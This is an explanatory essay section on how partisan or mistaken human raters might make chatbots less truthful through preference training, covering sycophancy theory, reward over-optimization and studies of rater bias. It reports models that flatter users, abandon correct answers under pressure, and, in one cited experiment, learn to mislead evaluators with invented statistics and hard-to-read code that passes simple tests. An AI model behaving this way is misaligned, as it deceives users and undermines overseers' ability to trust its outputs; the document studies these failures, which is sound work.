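These biases matter only for prompts on which one answer is true and another suits a political side better. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) used language models to classify 4.30 million public conversations with chatbots from 2023 to 2025, and found political content in 3.9% of them. The definition was broad enough to include questions about benefits, courts and official forms. In a check against human judgments, about 23% of the messages classified as political were not.

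The share ranged from 3.3% in the largest dataset to 18.7% among conversations that users chose to share publicly. None of the three datasets is a representative sample of chatbot use. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar figure of 3.5% for 42,300 conversations by American users, using a definition that excluded passing mentions of politics.

Training data seems to contain about as much political content, or slightly less. According to *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), politically engaged documents make up 2.46% of the datasets that developers use after a model's initial training. In one set of preference data, 1.88% of documents leaned left and 0.42% leaned right. These figures do not show whether the texts were false or which way the raters leaned.

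Few political prompts involve a disputed fact. Zu found that 65% of political messages asked for information or an explanation, while most of the rest asked for help with writing or documents. Political requests for information therefore make up about 2.5% of all prompts. Zu did not count questions about partisan facts separately, but if we guess that one in ten of these requests concerns a fact on which the parties disagree, the share is 0.25%, or 2,500 in a million comparisons. Raters can reward the falsehood only if the language model produces it. If we guess that a fifth of those pairs set a true answer against a false one, that leaves 500.

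With the starting values, a pool of raters who all found the falsehoods congenial would choose wrongly in about 45 more of those 500 pairs than an unbiased pool would. With the values from Schwalbe and colleagues, the difference is about 100 pairs. Both numbers are a tiny part of a million comparisons, and bias on this scale could hardly make a model noticeably less truthful overall.

The effect could be larger on the disputed questions themselves, since those 500 pairs may be most of the reward model's direct evidence about them. But the model also learns from many thousands of comparisons on other subjects in which raters preferred the accurate answer, and it may apply that preference to politics. Which influence is stronger probably depends on how consistent the partisan choices are. Forty-five scattered errors would look like ordinary noise, but the same number concentrated on a few popular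 myths could teach the reward model to favour those myths.

The number of political prompts also depends on how and when a company collects its data. In the largest dataset, Zu found political content in 2.6% of conversations with one user message but in 12.4% of those with eleven or more. After the Associated Press called the 2024 presidential election for Donald Trump, American users' political messages became more opinionated and emotional, while comparable conversations elsewhere did not. A company that collected long conversations and ratings from American users that November would probably have gathered considerably more partisan material than these averages suggest.

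## How training turns a reward bias into model behaviour

A reward model that scores a false answer above a true one changes what a chatbot tells its users only when developers train the language model to maximise that reward. The size of the change depends on the gap between the two scores, how strongly the developers optimise for the reward, and how often the model gave the false answer before training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out the mathematics for answers that endorse a user's mistaken belief.

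Shapira and colleagues begin with an agreement indicator, *A(x, y)*, which equals 1 if answer *y* endorses the view that prompt *x* conveys and 0 if it does not. The view may be stated or implied, as in the question of why Clinton went to jail. An answer gets 1 for endorsing the view whether or not the view is true, so they define a model's sycophancy as its average agreement on prompts that convey a false belief. Their main theorem also holds for other features of an answer, so it covers a model that repeats one party's myth to everyone.

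### The covariance theorem

Training of the kind OpenAI used for InstructGPT maximizes reward minus a penalty, with price β, for drifting away from the earlier model. Shapira and colleagues consider an ideal version that finds the best possible mix of answers to every prompt. If *s* = 1/β is the strength of training, that mix is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{s\,r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}$$

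where π₀ is the model before this step, which they call the base model, and *Z(x)* is the average of *e^(s·r)* over its answers. Training thus multiplies the probability of each answer by a weight that grows exponentially with its reward. At strength 2, one extra point of reward makes an answer about 7.4 times as likely relative to its rivals.

The theorem gives the resulting change in agreement:

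$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[A] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[A] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\!\left(A,\; e^{s\,r}\right)}{Z(x)}$$

The covariance is positive if, among the answers the base model already gives, the agreeing ones carry more weight on average than the correcting ones. If *p* is the share of base answers that agree, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the average weights of agreeing and correcting answers, the right-hand side becomes

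$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z(x)}$$

Suppose the base model gives an agreeing answer to the Clinton question 20% of the time, and every agreeing answer scores 0.5 points more than every correcting one. At strength 2, agreeing answers have a weight of *e*^(2 × 0.5), or 2.72, and correcting answers have a weight of 1. *Z* is 0.2 × 2.72 + 0.8 = 1.34, and the change is 0.16 × 1.72 / 1.34, or about 20 percentage points, so the trained model agrees about 40% of the time.

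The table repeats the calculation for other cases. Two of the gaps come from the earlier estimates of how raters would judge the Clinton question. The correct answer led by 0.83 points if all the raters were her critics, and by 1.30 points if none had a partisan bias.

| Agreement before training | Reward gap in favour of agreeing | Agreement at strength 2 | Agreement at strength 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
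| 20% | 0.50 | 40% | 97% |
| 20% | −0.83 (only Clinton's critics) | 5% | Under 0.1% |
| 20% | −1.30 (unbiased raters) | 2% | Under 0.1% |
| 1% | 0.50 | 3% | 60% |

Biased ratings can therefore still make a model more truthful. A pool made up entirely of Clinton's critics would reduce how often the model gives the false answer from 20% to 5%, because even they would choose the correct answer more often than not. Unbiased raters would reduce it further, to 2%.

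The last row shows the effect of the factor *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.16 for a model that agrees 20% of the time and 0.01 for one that agrees 1% of the time. Shapira and colleagues conclude that training barely changes a model that is confident in its own knowledge regardless of what the user believes.

That protection lasts only while the strength times the gap stays small, and a strength of 2 is low. InstructGPT's β of 0.02 corresponds to a strength of 50. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) gives 0.04 as the default for GRPO, another training algorithm, which corresponds to 25. Taken literally, either strength would make even the confident model almost certain to agree when the gap is 0.5. But real training presumably stops well short of the ideal solution, and reward scales differ, so these strengths can't be put straight into the formula.

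### From raters' choices to a reward gap

When training is very weak, the exponential is almost a straight line, so the change in agreement is roughly *s* × *p*(1 − *p*) × Δ, where Δ is the mean gap, the average reward of agreeing answers minus that of correcting ones. In the first example, this approximation gives 16 points, while the exact change is 20. The mean-gap condition follows from the formula, because if Δ is positive, sufficiently weak training makes the model agree more often.

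To trace Δ back to the raters, Shapira and colleagues look at mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them. A comparison between two agreeing answers cannot show whether raters favour agreement. Their mixed-pair bias statistic averages the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer:

$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_0}\left[\log\frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_0)}\right]$$

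where *y*₁ is an agreeing answer and *y*₀ a correcting one, both drawn from the base model. If raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time in every such pair, *B* is 0.41. When the ratings fit the Bradley-Terry model and there are enough of them, *B* equals the mean gap exactly.

*B* is defined for each prompt separately, so it can be positive for users on opposite sides of the same issue. When raters favour answers that match their own beliefs, *B* is positive if they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that author-coupled rating produces more sycophantic models.

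Agreeing answers can win most comparisons and still have a negative mean gap. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers are plausible and beat any correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is so crude that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of mixed pairs overall. But the log-odds are 0.41 for the plausible answers and −4.60 for the crude one, so the mean gap *B* is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09. Shapira and colleagues prove that the mean gap can be negative however close the win rate comes to 100%.

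A negative gap of this kind should not reassure a developer much. In the example, agreement falls only if the strength is below about 0.1. Above that, training has already suppressed the crude answer, and the plausible ones become more likely. At strength 2, a model that initially agreed 20% of the time would agree 34% of the time.

A politically divided pool of raters raises another difficulty, because a single Bradley-Terry model generally does not fit the combined ratings of two groups with opposite biases. Shapira and colleagues give an example with four answers in which *B* is 0.32 but the fitted reward has a mean gap of −0.07. They also prove that a *B* above 0.22 guarantees a positive gap if all the true and predicted probabilities for mixed pairs lie between 10% and 90% and the reward model's predictions are off by two percentage points on average.

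### Best-of-N and rare high scores

A developer can also use a reward model without retraining anything, by sampling *N* answers and keeping the one with the highest score. The change in agreement is then

$$N \cdot \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\!\left(A,\; U^{N-1}\right)$$

where *U* is the share of the base model's answers that score no higher than the one in question. Only the ranking matters. If every agreeing answer outscores every correcting one, choosing the best of four raises agreement from 20% to 59%, whether the gap is 0.5 points or 0.01.

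Best-of-N can multiply the frequency of any kind of answer by at most *N*, so a model that agrees 1% of the time will agree at most 4% of the time with four samples. The model's overall drift is also limited. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) cites an upper bound of log *N* − (*N* − 1)/*N* on the KL divergence, which is the average log-ratio that ordinary training penalises. With 32 samples, the bound is about 2.5.

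As optimization grows stronger, rare answers with very high scores count for more, and they can reverse the direction in which training changes the model's behaviour. In a variation on an example by Shapira and colleagues, every correcting answer scores 1, while 99% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 1%, perhaps the most eloquent, score 3. Correcting answers score much higher on average, but strong enough optimization can still favour agreement because the highest-scoring answers are agreeing ones.

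| | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Before training | 20% |
| Trained at strength 1 | 10% |
| Trained at strength 2 | 15% |
| Trained at strength 3 | 51% |
| Best of 4 | 1% |
| Best of 32 | 6% |

A developer who tested this model after light training would conclude that the reward was making it more truthful. The reversal can also favour truth if the rare high scores go to corrections, as in the original example.

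Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied an extreme form of this problem in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They proved that if a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge errors are not very rare, a language model can earn arbitrarily high reward while staying close to the base model and being no more useful than it, so a penalty for drifting from the base model would not prevent the problem. The two public reward models they tested seemed to have light-tailed scores, so this extreme case looks unlikely for them.

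### The reward-tilt experiment

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using questions from existing tests of general knowledge and common misconceptions. In some prompts the user suggested an answer, for example that muscle can turn into fat without exercise. In others the user challenged the model's first answer by asking whether it was sure.

Researchers generated 64 answers to each prompt under an instruction to support the user's view, and another 64 under an instruction to put accuracy first and correct the user. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons, scored the answers. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the answers meant to support the user's view had the higher average score. This share was similar for all three models, although the largest had more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest. It was slightly higher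 on prompts where the user challenged an earlier answer.

These rewards therefore favoured correction on most prompts, but training on them would not necessarily reduce agreement overall. Suppose a model agrees 20% of the time on every prompt, and the gap is 0.5 on 35% of prompts and −0.5 on the rest. At strength 2, agreement rises to 40% on the first group and falls to 8% on the others, so the average barely changes. At strength 10, the average reaches 34%. Strong training pushes the model towards always agreeing or never agreeing on each prompt, so the overall rate approaches the share of prompts with a positive gap.

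The figure of 30% to 40% is an imperfect estimate of bias towards falsehood. The two instructions may have produced answers that differed in confidence or warmth as well as agreement, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or emotional tone. Their prompt templates also include one in which the user suggests the correct answer, where a preference for agreement would be harmless. The result does not isolate the effect of political motives, or even of the raters, since a reward model could give the myth about muscle a higher score because it had learned too little about physiology.

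They then tested whether the tilt predicts how behaviour changes. They divided the prompts by the sign of the tilt, sampled fresh answers to each from a different language model, and kept the answer that the reward model scored highest. As the number of samples grew, sycophancy rose on prompts with a positive tilt and fell on the others. Some match was to be expected, because they used the same reward model to measure the tilt and pick the answers. The result is still useful because a tilt measured on answers written to instructions carried over to answers that another model gave without them.

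That language model also became more sycophantic after reinforcement learning. This fits the theory, but a comparison of one pair of models cannot establish how much of the increase came from rater bias.

### A penalty for agreement

If a reward favours agreement, developers can subtract the advantage. Shapira and colleagues looked for a model that agrees with false beliefs no more often than the base model did but otherwise stays as close as possible, in KL divergence, to the model that ordinary training would produce. They proved that exactly one such model exists. Developers would obtain it by training on the reward *r* − λ*A* for prompts that convey a false belief, with

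$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{s}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

With a constant gap of 0.5, λ is exactly 0.5, and agreement stays at 20% instead of rising to 40%. With a gap of −0.83, λ is zero, and agreement still falls to 5%. The correction does not change the relative probabilities among agreeing answers or among corrective answers. It also does not reduce sycophancy that the base model already had.

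Calculating a separate penalty λ for every prompt would be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all prompts with false beliefs. The single penalty keeps average agreement at its old level, but agreement can still rise on some prompts if it falls on others.

Both versions need a reliable detector of agreement, which is hard to build for implied views and selective framing. A language model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. The developers must also know which beliefs are false. They can look this up for a question about Clinton's criminal record, but on disputed political claims, a biased judgment would put partisan bias back into the reward.

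A detector may also fail to separate unwarranted agreement from agreement in general. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) found that a pattern in a model's internal activity, thought to represent sycophancy, tracked agreement of any kind. Suppressing it reduced agreement with correct factual statements by 30% when the prompts were neutrally worded. According to *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), deferring to users and learning from other information in the prompt use overlapping weights. A crude penalty on sycophancy might therefore make a model worse at accepting valid corrections.

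Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, had already tried a penalty of this form. They trained a probe, a small classifier applied to a reward model's internal activity, to score answers for sycophancy, and subtracted a multiple of that score from the reward. A language model commented on 300 poems that the user claimed to like or dislike. When the researchers used the ordinary reward to pick the best of up to 32 comments, the chosen comments followed the user's opinion more closely as the number of samples grew, whereas with the penalty they followed it less.

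The experiment shows that the approach can work for flattery about poems, where there is no false belief to correct. Papadatos and Freedman left for later research whether the approach makes answers worse, and Shapira and colleagues did not test their own penalty in training.

### What idealised training leaves out

The theory assumes unlimited ratings and a reward model that represents them as well as possible. Real reward models also make errors unrelated to the raters' preferences, and strong training exploits these errors, which is called reward over-optimization. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes simulations by Gao and colleagues in which a fixed reward model stood in for human judges. As training moved the language model further from its starting point, the reward from this stand-in rose at first and then declined. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large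 Models* (2026) reports similar declines for direct preference optimization.

The stand-in judge in those simulations was right by definition, but partisan raters can be wrong. A reward model that predicts their judgments more accurately would reduce over-optimization but reproduce their bias more faithfully. The penalty for drifting from the original model would not correct that bias either, because, as *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) points out, it limits the size of the change but not its direction.

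The formulas also treat every prompt separately, as if training on the Clinton question could not affect an answer about vaccines, but a real model uses the same weights for both. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, show how far a model can depart from the prompt-by-prompt theory. They studied OLMo 3, an open model whose developers published the training data. When exactly one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, that answer was labelled the better one only 10.6% of the time. The theory would predict less sycophancy on such prompts.

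Yet after training on these pairs, the model gave up correct answers under user pressure 32% of the time, compared with 12% before. Much of the increase came from pairs in which a large language model wrote every preferred answer and a much smaller one wrote every rejected answer. The large model was over 20 times as sycophantic as the small one, and the trained model seems to have picked up this difference from answers that looked neutral. When Blank and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected labels, the rate fell to 0.6%.

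The preferences in this data came from AI systems, so the result does not show that human political bias spreads in the same way. It does mean a developer cannot infer a model's behaviour only by counting how often the data rewards a false premise. Remedies, however, can fail to carry over from one subject to another. Papadatos and Freedman describe an earlier attempt to reduce sycophancy by training on questions about language research. The training worked on those questions but did not help on political or philosophical ones.

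The theory takes the base model's behaviour as given, but much of a chatbot's sycophancy may already be present before preference training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy in three open models at each stage of training, using three tests, one of which included political opinions. Once the models had learned to follow instructions, but before preference training, they already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after it. Preference training increased sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

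Yang and colleagues found that preference training made OLMo 3 give up correct answers only about 3 percentage points more often, compared with 20 points in the other study. They tested the model with escalating rebuttals on mathematical and medical questions, and it was already giving way about 60% of the time before that training. The measured effect of preference training evidently depends a great deal on the test.

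*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) explains some of the disagreement by separating two behaviours. Models that had only learned to continue text already leaned towards an answer suggested in the prompt. The tendency to drop an answer after the user objected came mostly from later training, and in the models with intermediate versions available, it appeared before preference training began.

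Their results also show that a model's knowledge only sometimes protects it from adopting a user's error. When a user's wrong suggestion came before the question, fully trained models rarely adopted it if they had been confident of the right answer. When the same suggestion came after the model had answered, several models abandoned their most confident answers almost as readily as their least confident ones. In the formula, *p* is the rate of agreement after the user makes a suggestion. A model that can correctly say that Clinton never went to jail may therefore still agree often with a user who says he did, and a biased reward can amplify that agreement.

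Results from the earlier stages don't fully rule out human raters as a source of sycophancy. Yang and colleagues point out that other companies' chatbots wrote much of the example text used to teach these open models to follow instructions. Those chatbots had already been through preference training, so some of the sycophancy in the examples may have come from the people who rated the chatbots' answers.

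## What raters and preference datasets have been found to reward

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known study of whether human raters reward agreement, which in theory would make models more sycophantic. The researchers tested how chatbots responded to users' opinions, analysed thousands of choices by Anthropic's raters, and asked people to choose between corrections and persuasive falsehoods. Raters and reward models sometimes favoured agreement over truth. The researchers did not record what the raters believed, so the results are much weaker evidence about motivated reasoning.

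### Five assistants in 2023

Sharma and colleagues ran four tests on Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, all in public use at the time.

In one test, the assistants commented on arguments, poems and maths solutions. They were more positive about a text when the user claimed to like it or to have written it, and more negative when the user claimed to dislike it. In another test, the user responded to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 admitted to mistakes it had not made on 98% of questions. It changed its answer 86% of the time, compared with 32% for GPT-4, and changes from right to wrong were more common than the reverse. The pattern was much the same when the assistant had said it was at least 95% certain of its answer.

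In the other two tests, the user's question contained a mistake. When users tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with GPT-4 the least affected. When users credited a famous poem to the wrong poet and asked for an analysis, the assistants often repeated the error, although they could name the real poet when asked directly.

Few of these questions concerned politics, and the tests alone cannot show what caused the behaviour. All five assistants had been trained partly with human feedback, so Sharma and colleagues then examined the feedback itself.

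### What 15,000 choices rewarded

They took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of choices by Anthropic's raters, using only the part in which raters picked the more helpful answer. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, which was more authoritative, and which agreed better with the user's "preferences, biases, and beliefs". A logistic regression then estimated how much each feature contributed to the raters' choices:

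$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{23} \alpha_i\,\phi_i\Big)$$

Here φᵢ is 1 if answer *A* has more of feature *i*, −1 if answer *B* does, and 0 if they are about equal, and αᵢ is the feature's weight. This is the Bradley-Terry model again, but the difference in reward is now a weighted sum over named features.

The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices that were not used to fit it, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters rewarded both truthfulness and agreement with the user. Agreement was consistently among the most influential features, although an authoritative tone mattered more in some versions of the analysis.

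An answer that wins 56% of the time instead of 50% has a reward advantage of 0.24. If nothing offset that advantage, training at strength 2 would raise how often a model agrees with the user from 20% to about 29%. But when the user is wrong, an answer that agrees loses the reward for truthfulness. If agreement and truthfulness each raised the win rate by 6 percentage points, they would cancel out, and the choice would depend on other things, such as which answer sounded more confident.

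The agreement feature also covers much more than sycophancy. For example, it includes giving a vegetarian recipe to a user who asked for one. The regression does not separate such harmless cases from agreement with a false belief, so it can't show how much raters reward agreement with false beliefs. GPT-4's judgment of which answer was more truthful also can't replace a fact-check.

This dataset also cannot show whether raters preferred answers that agreed with their own views or answers that agreed with the user's, because the raters were the users. Anthropic's crowd workers held the conversations themselves and chose between the answers as they went along.

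*Dataset Featurization* (2025) analysed the same dataset without choosing the features in advance. Educational content and a clear division into sections had two of the largest positive weights (0.283 and 0.206), while a feature labelled "implies a misunderstanding" had a large negative weight (−0.215). This could mean that raters penalized answers for telling users they were mistaken, but the label could equally describe answers that misunderstood the question, which any rater would mark down.

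### Mixed results from optimization

Sharma and colleagues next tested the effect of optimizing for such preferences. They used the reward model behind Claude 2, which Anthropic had trained on human judgments of helpfulness and AI judgments of harmlessness. For comparison, they also ran the same reward model on conversations that opened with a request for truthful answers, which made it reward sycophancy less.

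When selecting the best of up to 32 answers, the ordinary reward model consistently chose more sycophantic ones than the version with the added request. But in two of three tests, the answers it chose were still less sycophantic than the language model's unselected output. In those tests, they followed users' wrong suggestions less often and repeated fewer false claims about who wrote a poem.

As Anthropic trained Claude 2 against this reward model with reinforcement learning, however, the model's feedback followed users' tastes more closely, and it repeated more of their mistakes about poets. A second model, trained against another reward model, became more biased in its feedback and more likely to agree with wrong suggestions, but showed no clear trend in repeating mistakes about poets.

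The same reward model therefore reduced one kind of sycophancy under best-of-N and increased it under reinforcement learning. This is consistent with the covariance theorem, because the two methods started from different language models and reinforcement learning used a different mix of prompts.

### Corrections against persuasive falsehoods

In the last experiment, a truthful response had to disagree with the user. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and had an imaginary user state each one and ask for a comment. They sorted the misconceptions into eight levels of difficulty, based on the probability Claude 2 assigned to each being true. That probability was below 5% for 84% of them.

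Some of the competing answers were bare corrections, such as "That seems wrong to me." Others corrected the user and explained why. The sycophantic answers were paragraphs arguing that the misconception was true. To produce them, the researchers instructed a language model to deceive people subtly, generated 4,096 answers for each misconception, and kept the one a reward model scored highest.

Claude 2's reward model scored the sycophantic answer above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored an explained correction above the sycophantic answer, but at the hardest level it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time.

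Neither number is a good estimate of how often raters reward falsehood. A bare correction gives no reason or information, so raters could prefer a full paragraph without having any preference for agreement. The 45% figure comes from only about 33 misconceptions, and the researchers gave the falsehoods an advantage by selecting each from thousands of drafts. They wanted to know what would happen if a very capable model produced answers designed to please, which are a harder test than ordinary wrong answers.

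For each misconception, five crowd workers chose between an explained correction and a sycophantic answer, making 1,330 choices in all. Their only instructions were to say which answer was better and not to look anything up. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions.

When Sharma and colleagues used the reward model to choose among many answers from the deceptive model, it often chose a misleading answer even though a truthful one was available. At the hardest level, they generated 4,096 answers to each prompt. The answer the reward model scored highest failed to refute the misconception about 75% of the time. A judge that always picked a truthful answer when there was one would have failed only about 25% of the time.

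### Why those raters chose falsehoods

Sharma and colleagues expected the crowd workers' judgments to be more reliable because other people had stated the misconceptions, leaving the workers with no stated opinion of their own to defend. But the experiment does not show whether workers who chose a falsehood did so because it matched their own belief, because it agreed with the user, because they did not know it was false, or because they preferred the better-written paragraph.

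Several of the most politically charged misconceptions on the list are at the easiest level, including the claims that climate change is a hoax and that vaccines are dangerous. The hardest level includes claims that Georgia produces the most peaches in the United States, that all rocks are solid, and that every non-constant polynomial has at least one real root. Hardly anyone's political identity depends on these, so raters had little reason to want a particular answer on the questions where they did worst. Ignorance and persuasive writing therefore seem to explain most of those errors better than motivated reasoning does.

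They are also enough to explain the result. In the simple model of choice used earlier, raters with no political bias pick the falsehood 45% of the time if their truth sensitivity is about 0.18. Such a low value is plausible for someone who will spend only three minutes on a question about polynomials and isn't allowed to use a search engine.

This does not rule out motivated reasoning. If one in five crowd workers were committed climate sceptics and chose the false answer about climate change, the average would still look reassuring. Detecting such a bias would require information about the raters.

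### What raters want from political answers

Some newer datasets record who the raters are. PRISM, for example, which Kirk and colleagues published in 2024, links ratings to a survey of the people who gave them. Its participants started conversations with chatbots about values and controversial subjects, then rated the answers.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) analysed seven preference datasets, including PRISM and HH-RLHF, in *What's in My Human Feedback?* They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks down the difference between two answers into a handful of features, and used a language model to describe each feature in words. They then measured how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, after accounting for length.

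PRISM's raters preferred a neutral, formal tone without partisan language (a gain of 9 percentage points) and answers that gave substantive information about abortion (a gain of 11). They disliked answers that asserted definite opinions (a loss of 8) and answers that declined to give a personal opinion on a controversial topic (a loss of 14). These raters seem to have wanted chatbots to engage with political questions without taking sides, which would be surprising if they were looking for support for their own party.

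These are averages over all raters, however, so opposite partisan preferences could have cancelled out, as in the evenly split pools considered earlier. Movva and colleagues estimated individual raters' preferences in another dataset, Community Alignment, but to personalize answers, not to study partisanship.

Community Alignment also shows how hard it is to infer a political motive from a feature of an answer. Answers that emphasized sustainability were 34 points less likely to win, the largest effect among the examples Movva and colleagues highlight. Some raters may have objected to environmentalism, but others may have wanted practical suggestions and found a paragraph about eco-friendly options irrelevant.

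A more basic limitation for the study of untruthfulness is that Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers. They did this because correctness might otherwise dominate the raters' choices, and their method is unlikely to detect correctness. The filter is meant to remove questions such as whether Clinton went to jail, so the results describe what raters want when there is no single right answer.

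### Models trained on one side's judgments

A more direct approach is to train separate models on the judgments of liberals and conservatives and compare the results. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, with 1,095 participants in the United States and Germany. Each participant rated five answers to prompts on gender-related subjects, and the answers came from the same set for all groups. Many of the prompts came from tests designed to provoke offensive responses.

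Conservatives rated the answers higher than liberals did for sensitivity and emotional awareness. The two groups did not differ significantly in their ratings of toxicity, stereotyping or helpfulness. Raters within each group also disagreed a great deal, so a developer could not have predicted any single rating much better by knowing the rater's politics.

Ali and colleagues used direct preference optimization to train two versions of each of seven language models, one on liberals' ratings and one on conservatives' ratings. The versions trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 percentage points higher for emotional awareness, as judged by another AI model. There was no similar difference in toxicity.

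The experiment confirms that political differences between raters can carry through training into a model's behaviour, even when the raters are far from unanimous. It does not show that either group taught the models anything false, because nobody rated the answers for accuracy. Conservatives may have preferred a different style or rated more generously.

Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) address truth more directly in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*. They built training data from the American Trends Panel, a Pew Research Center survey series. For each question, a language model wrote replies arguing for the different answers. In the Democratic dataset, the preferred reply was the one that matched the most common answer among Democrats, and the Republican dataset worked the same way. Each party's dataset contained about 28,000 pairs of replies on 939 questions. They also built datasets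 for other groups, such as men, women and people on low incomes, and trained four small open models on each dataset.

Training on these pairs made the models more likely to give their group's usual answer to questions that were not in the training data. On questions where groups disagreed, a model trained with direct preference optimization chose its own group's answer 41% of the time and another group's answer 28% of the time. Before training, both figures were 29%. The gap was largest for political groups.

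Zhao and colleagues then tested the models on trivia questions and common misconceptions, with no hint of the user's politics. In some prompts, the user doubted the correct answer or suggested a wrong one. This made the models less accurate, and the size of the drop did not depend detectably on which group's opinions a model had learned. When the user challenged an answer after the model had given it, the models trained on Democrats' opinions abandoned fewer correct answers than they had before training, while those trained on Republicans' opinions did not improve. The researchers trained each version only once, so the difference between the parties could be partly due to chance.

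One-sided training thus gave the models one side's opinions but did not reliably make them more willing to accept a user's mistakes. In another test, the models judged people who described a personal conflict and asked whether they were in the wrong. Where the two parties' models differed most, each tended to argue the position its own training data had taken on a related survey question. Zhao and colleagues similarly interpret this as a transferred moral stance, not deference to the person writing.

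This is what one would expect from self-agreement in a one-sided pool. But the training data was much more consistent than real ratings would be. It matched what raters would produce if they always voted for their party's most common answer, and it covered matters of opinion, where neither answer is false. Whether ordinary partisans would teach a model factual errors in the same way remains untested.

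### Sycophancy without ratings

Imitation is a strong alternative to biased ratings as an explanation of sycophancy. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez and colleagues (2022) had imaginary users introduce themselves and their views, for example as a liberal or a conservative, before asking a multiple-choice question. Models tended to give the answer that suited the user's description, to a similar degree with or without RLHF.

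A model trained only to continue text could easily learn this habit without any rater rewarding it. People who talk to each other online often share opinions, so a statement of political views is a good clue to what the next speaker will say.

Sharma and colleagues likewise found sycophancy in Claude 2 at the start of reinforcement learning and concluded that earlier stages of training had probably contributed. Their more modest argument about ratings is that reinforcement learning should have removed the sycophancy if the reward model had strongly discouraged it, and the sycophancy remained. In the later measurements on open models described above, most of the behaviour was also present before preference training. Raters may therefore be responsible more for failing to remove sycophancy than for creating it, and they could fail in this way without any partisan motive.

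### Wrong answers that become more convincing

Ratings can also produce untruthful answers when the raters are trying to be accurate. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one model to answer questions about long stories and articles and another to write computer programs. The first chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Its reward came from a model of human judgments, which were either general ones from a public website where users compare chatbots or ones specific to the task. The second earned a reward if its program passed the two simplest tests, which imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

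Experienced readers and programmers then judged whether the models' answers were correct, with three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program. They earned more for correct judgments. Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but evaluators approved their answers more often. The last two columns show how often evaluators accepted an answer as correct on questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

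| | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the reading model supported its wrong answers with invented statistics, selective quotations and arguments that no longer contradicted themselves. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the simple tests evaluators tended to try.

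Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in this experiment. The software had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the shortened texts lacked the information the model needed to work out the right answer. The reward model never saw the story, so it could reward convincing answers but had no way to check whether they were correct.

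Chandna and colleagues repeated the reading experiment with the general reward. They gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model and made some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, instead of staying near chance as it had before. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators or rerun the other two experiments, although they found that about a third of the programming problems had also been cut short.

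They accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but doubt that the original experiment shows how strong that incentive is in ordinary training. Their corrected version of the experiment suggests that a model has much less to gain from persuasion when it can find the right answer and the reward model can recognise it.

The original result may still apply where those conditions fail. A crowd worker who isn't allowed to look up an unfamiliar claim can judge it by little except how convincing the answer sounds, much like a reward model without access to the story. Training on that worker's choices could teach a model to argue well for falsehoods, even if the worker has no stake in which answer is true. If a chatbot learned a political falsehood this way, an outside observer could not distinguish it from one taught by partisan raters.

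### A political lean from training on facts

A model's political lean is also poor evidence of its raters' politics, although a shift to the left makes it natural to suspect that the raters were mostly liberal. Santurkar and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models tend to move left when developers fine-tune them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes a shift after RLHF towards the opinions of liberal, richer and better-educated people, and away from those of older and religious people.

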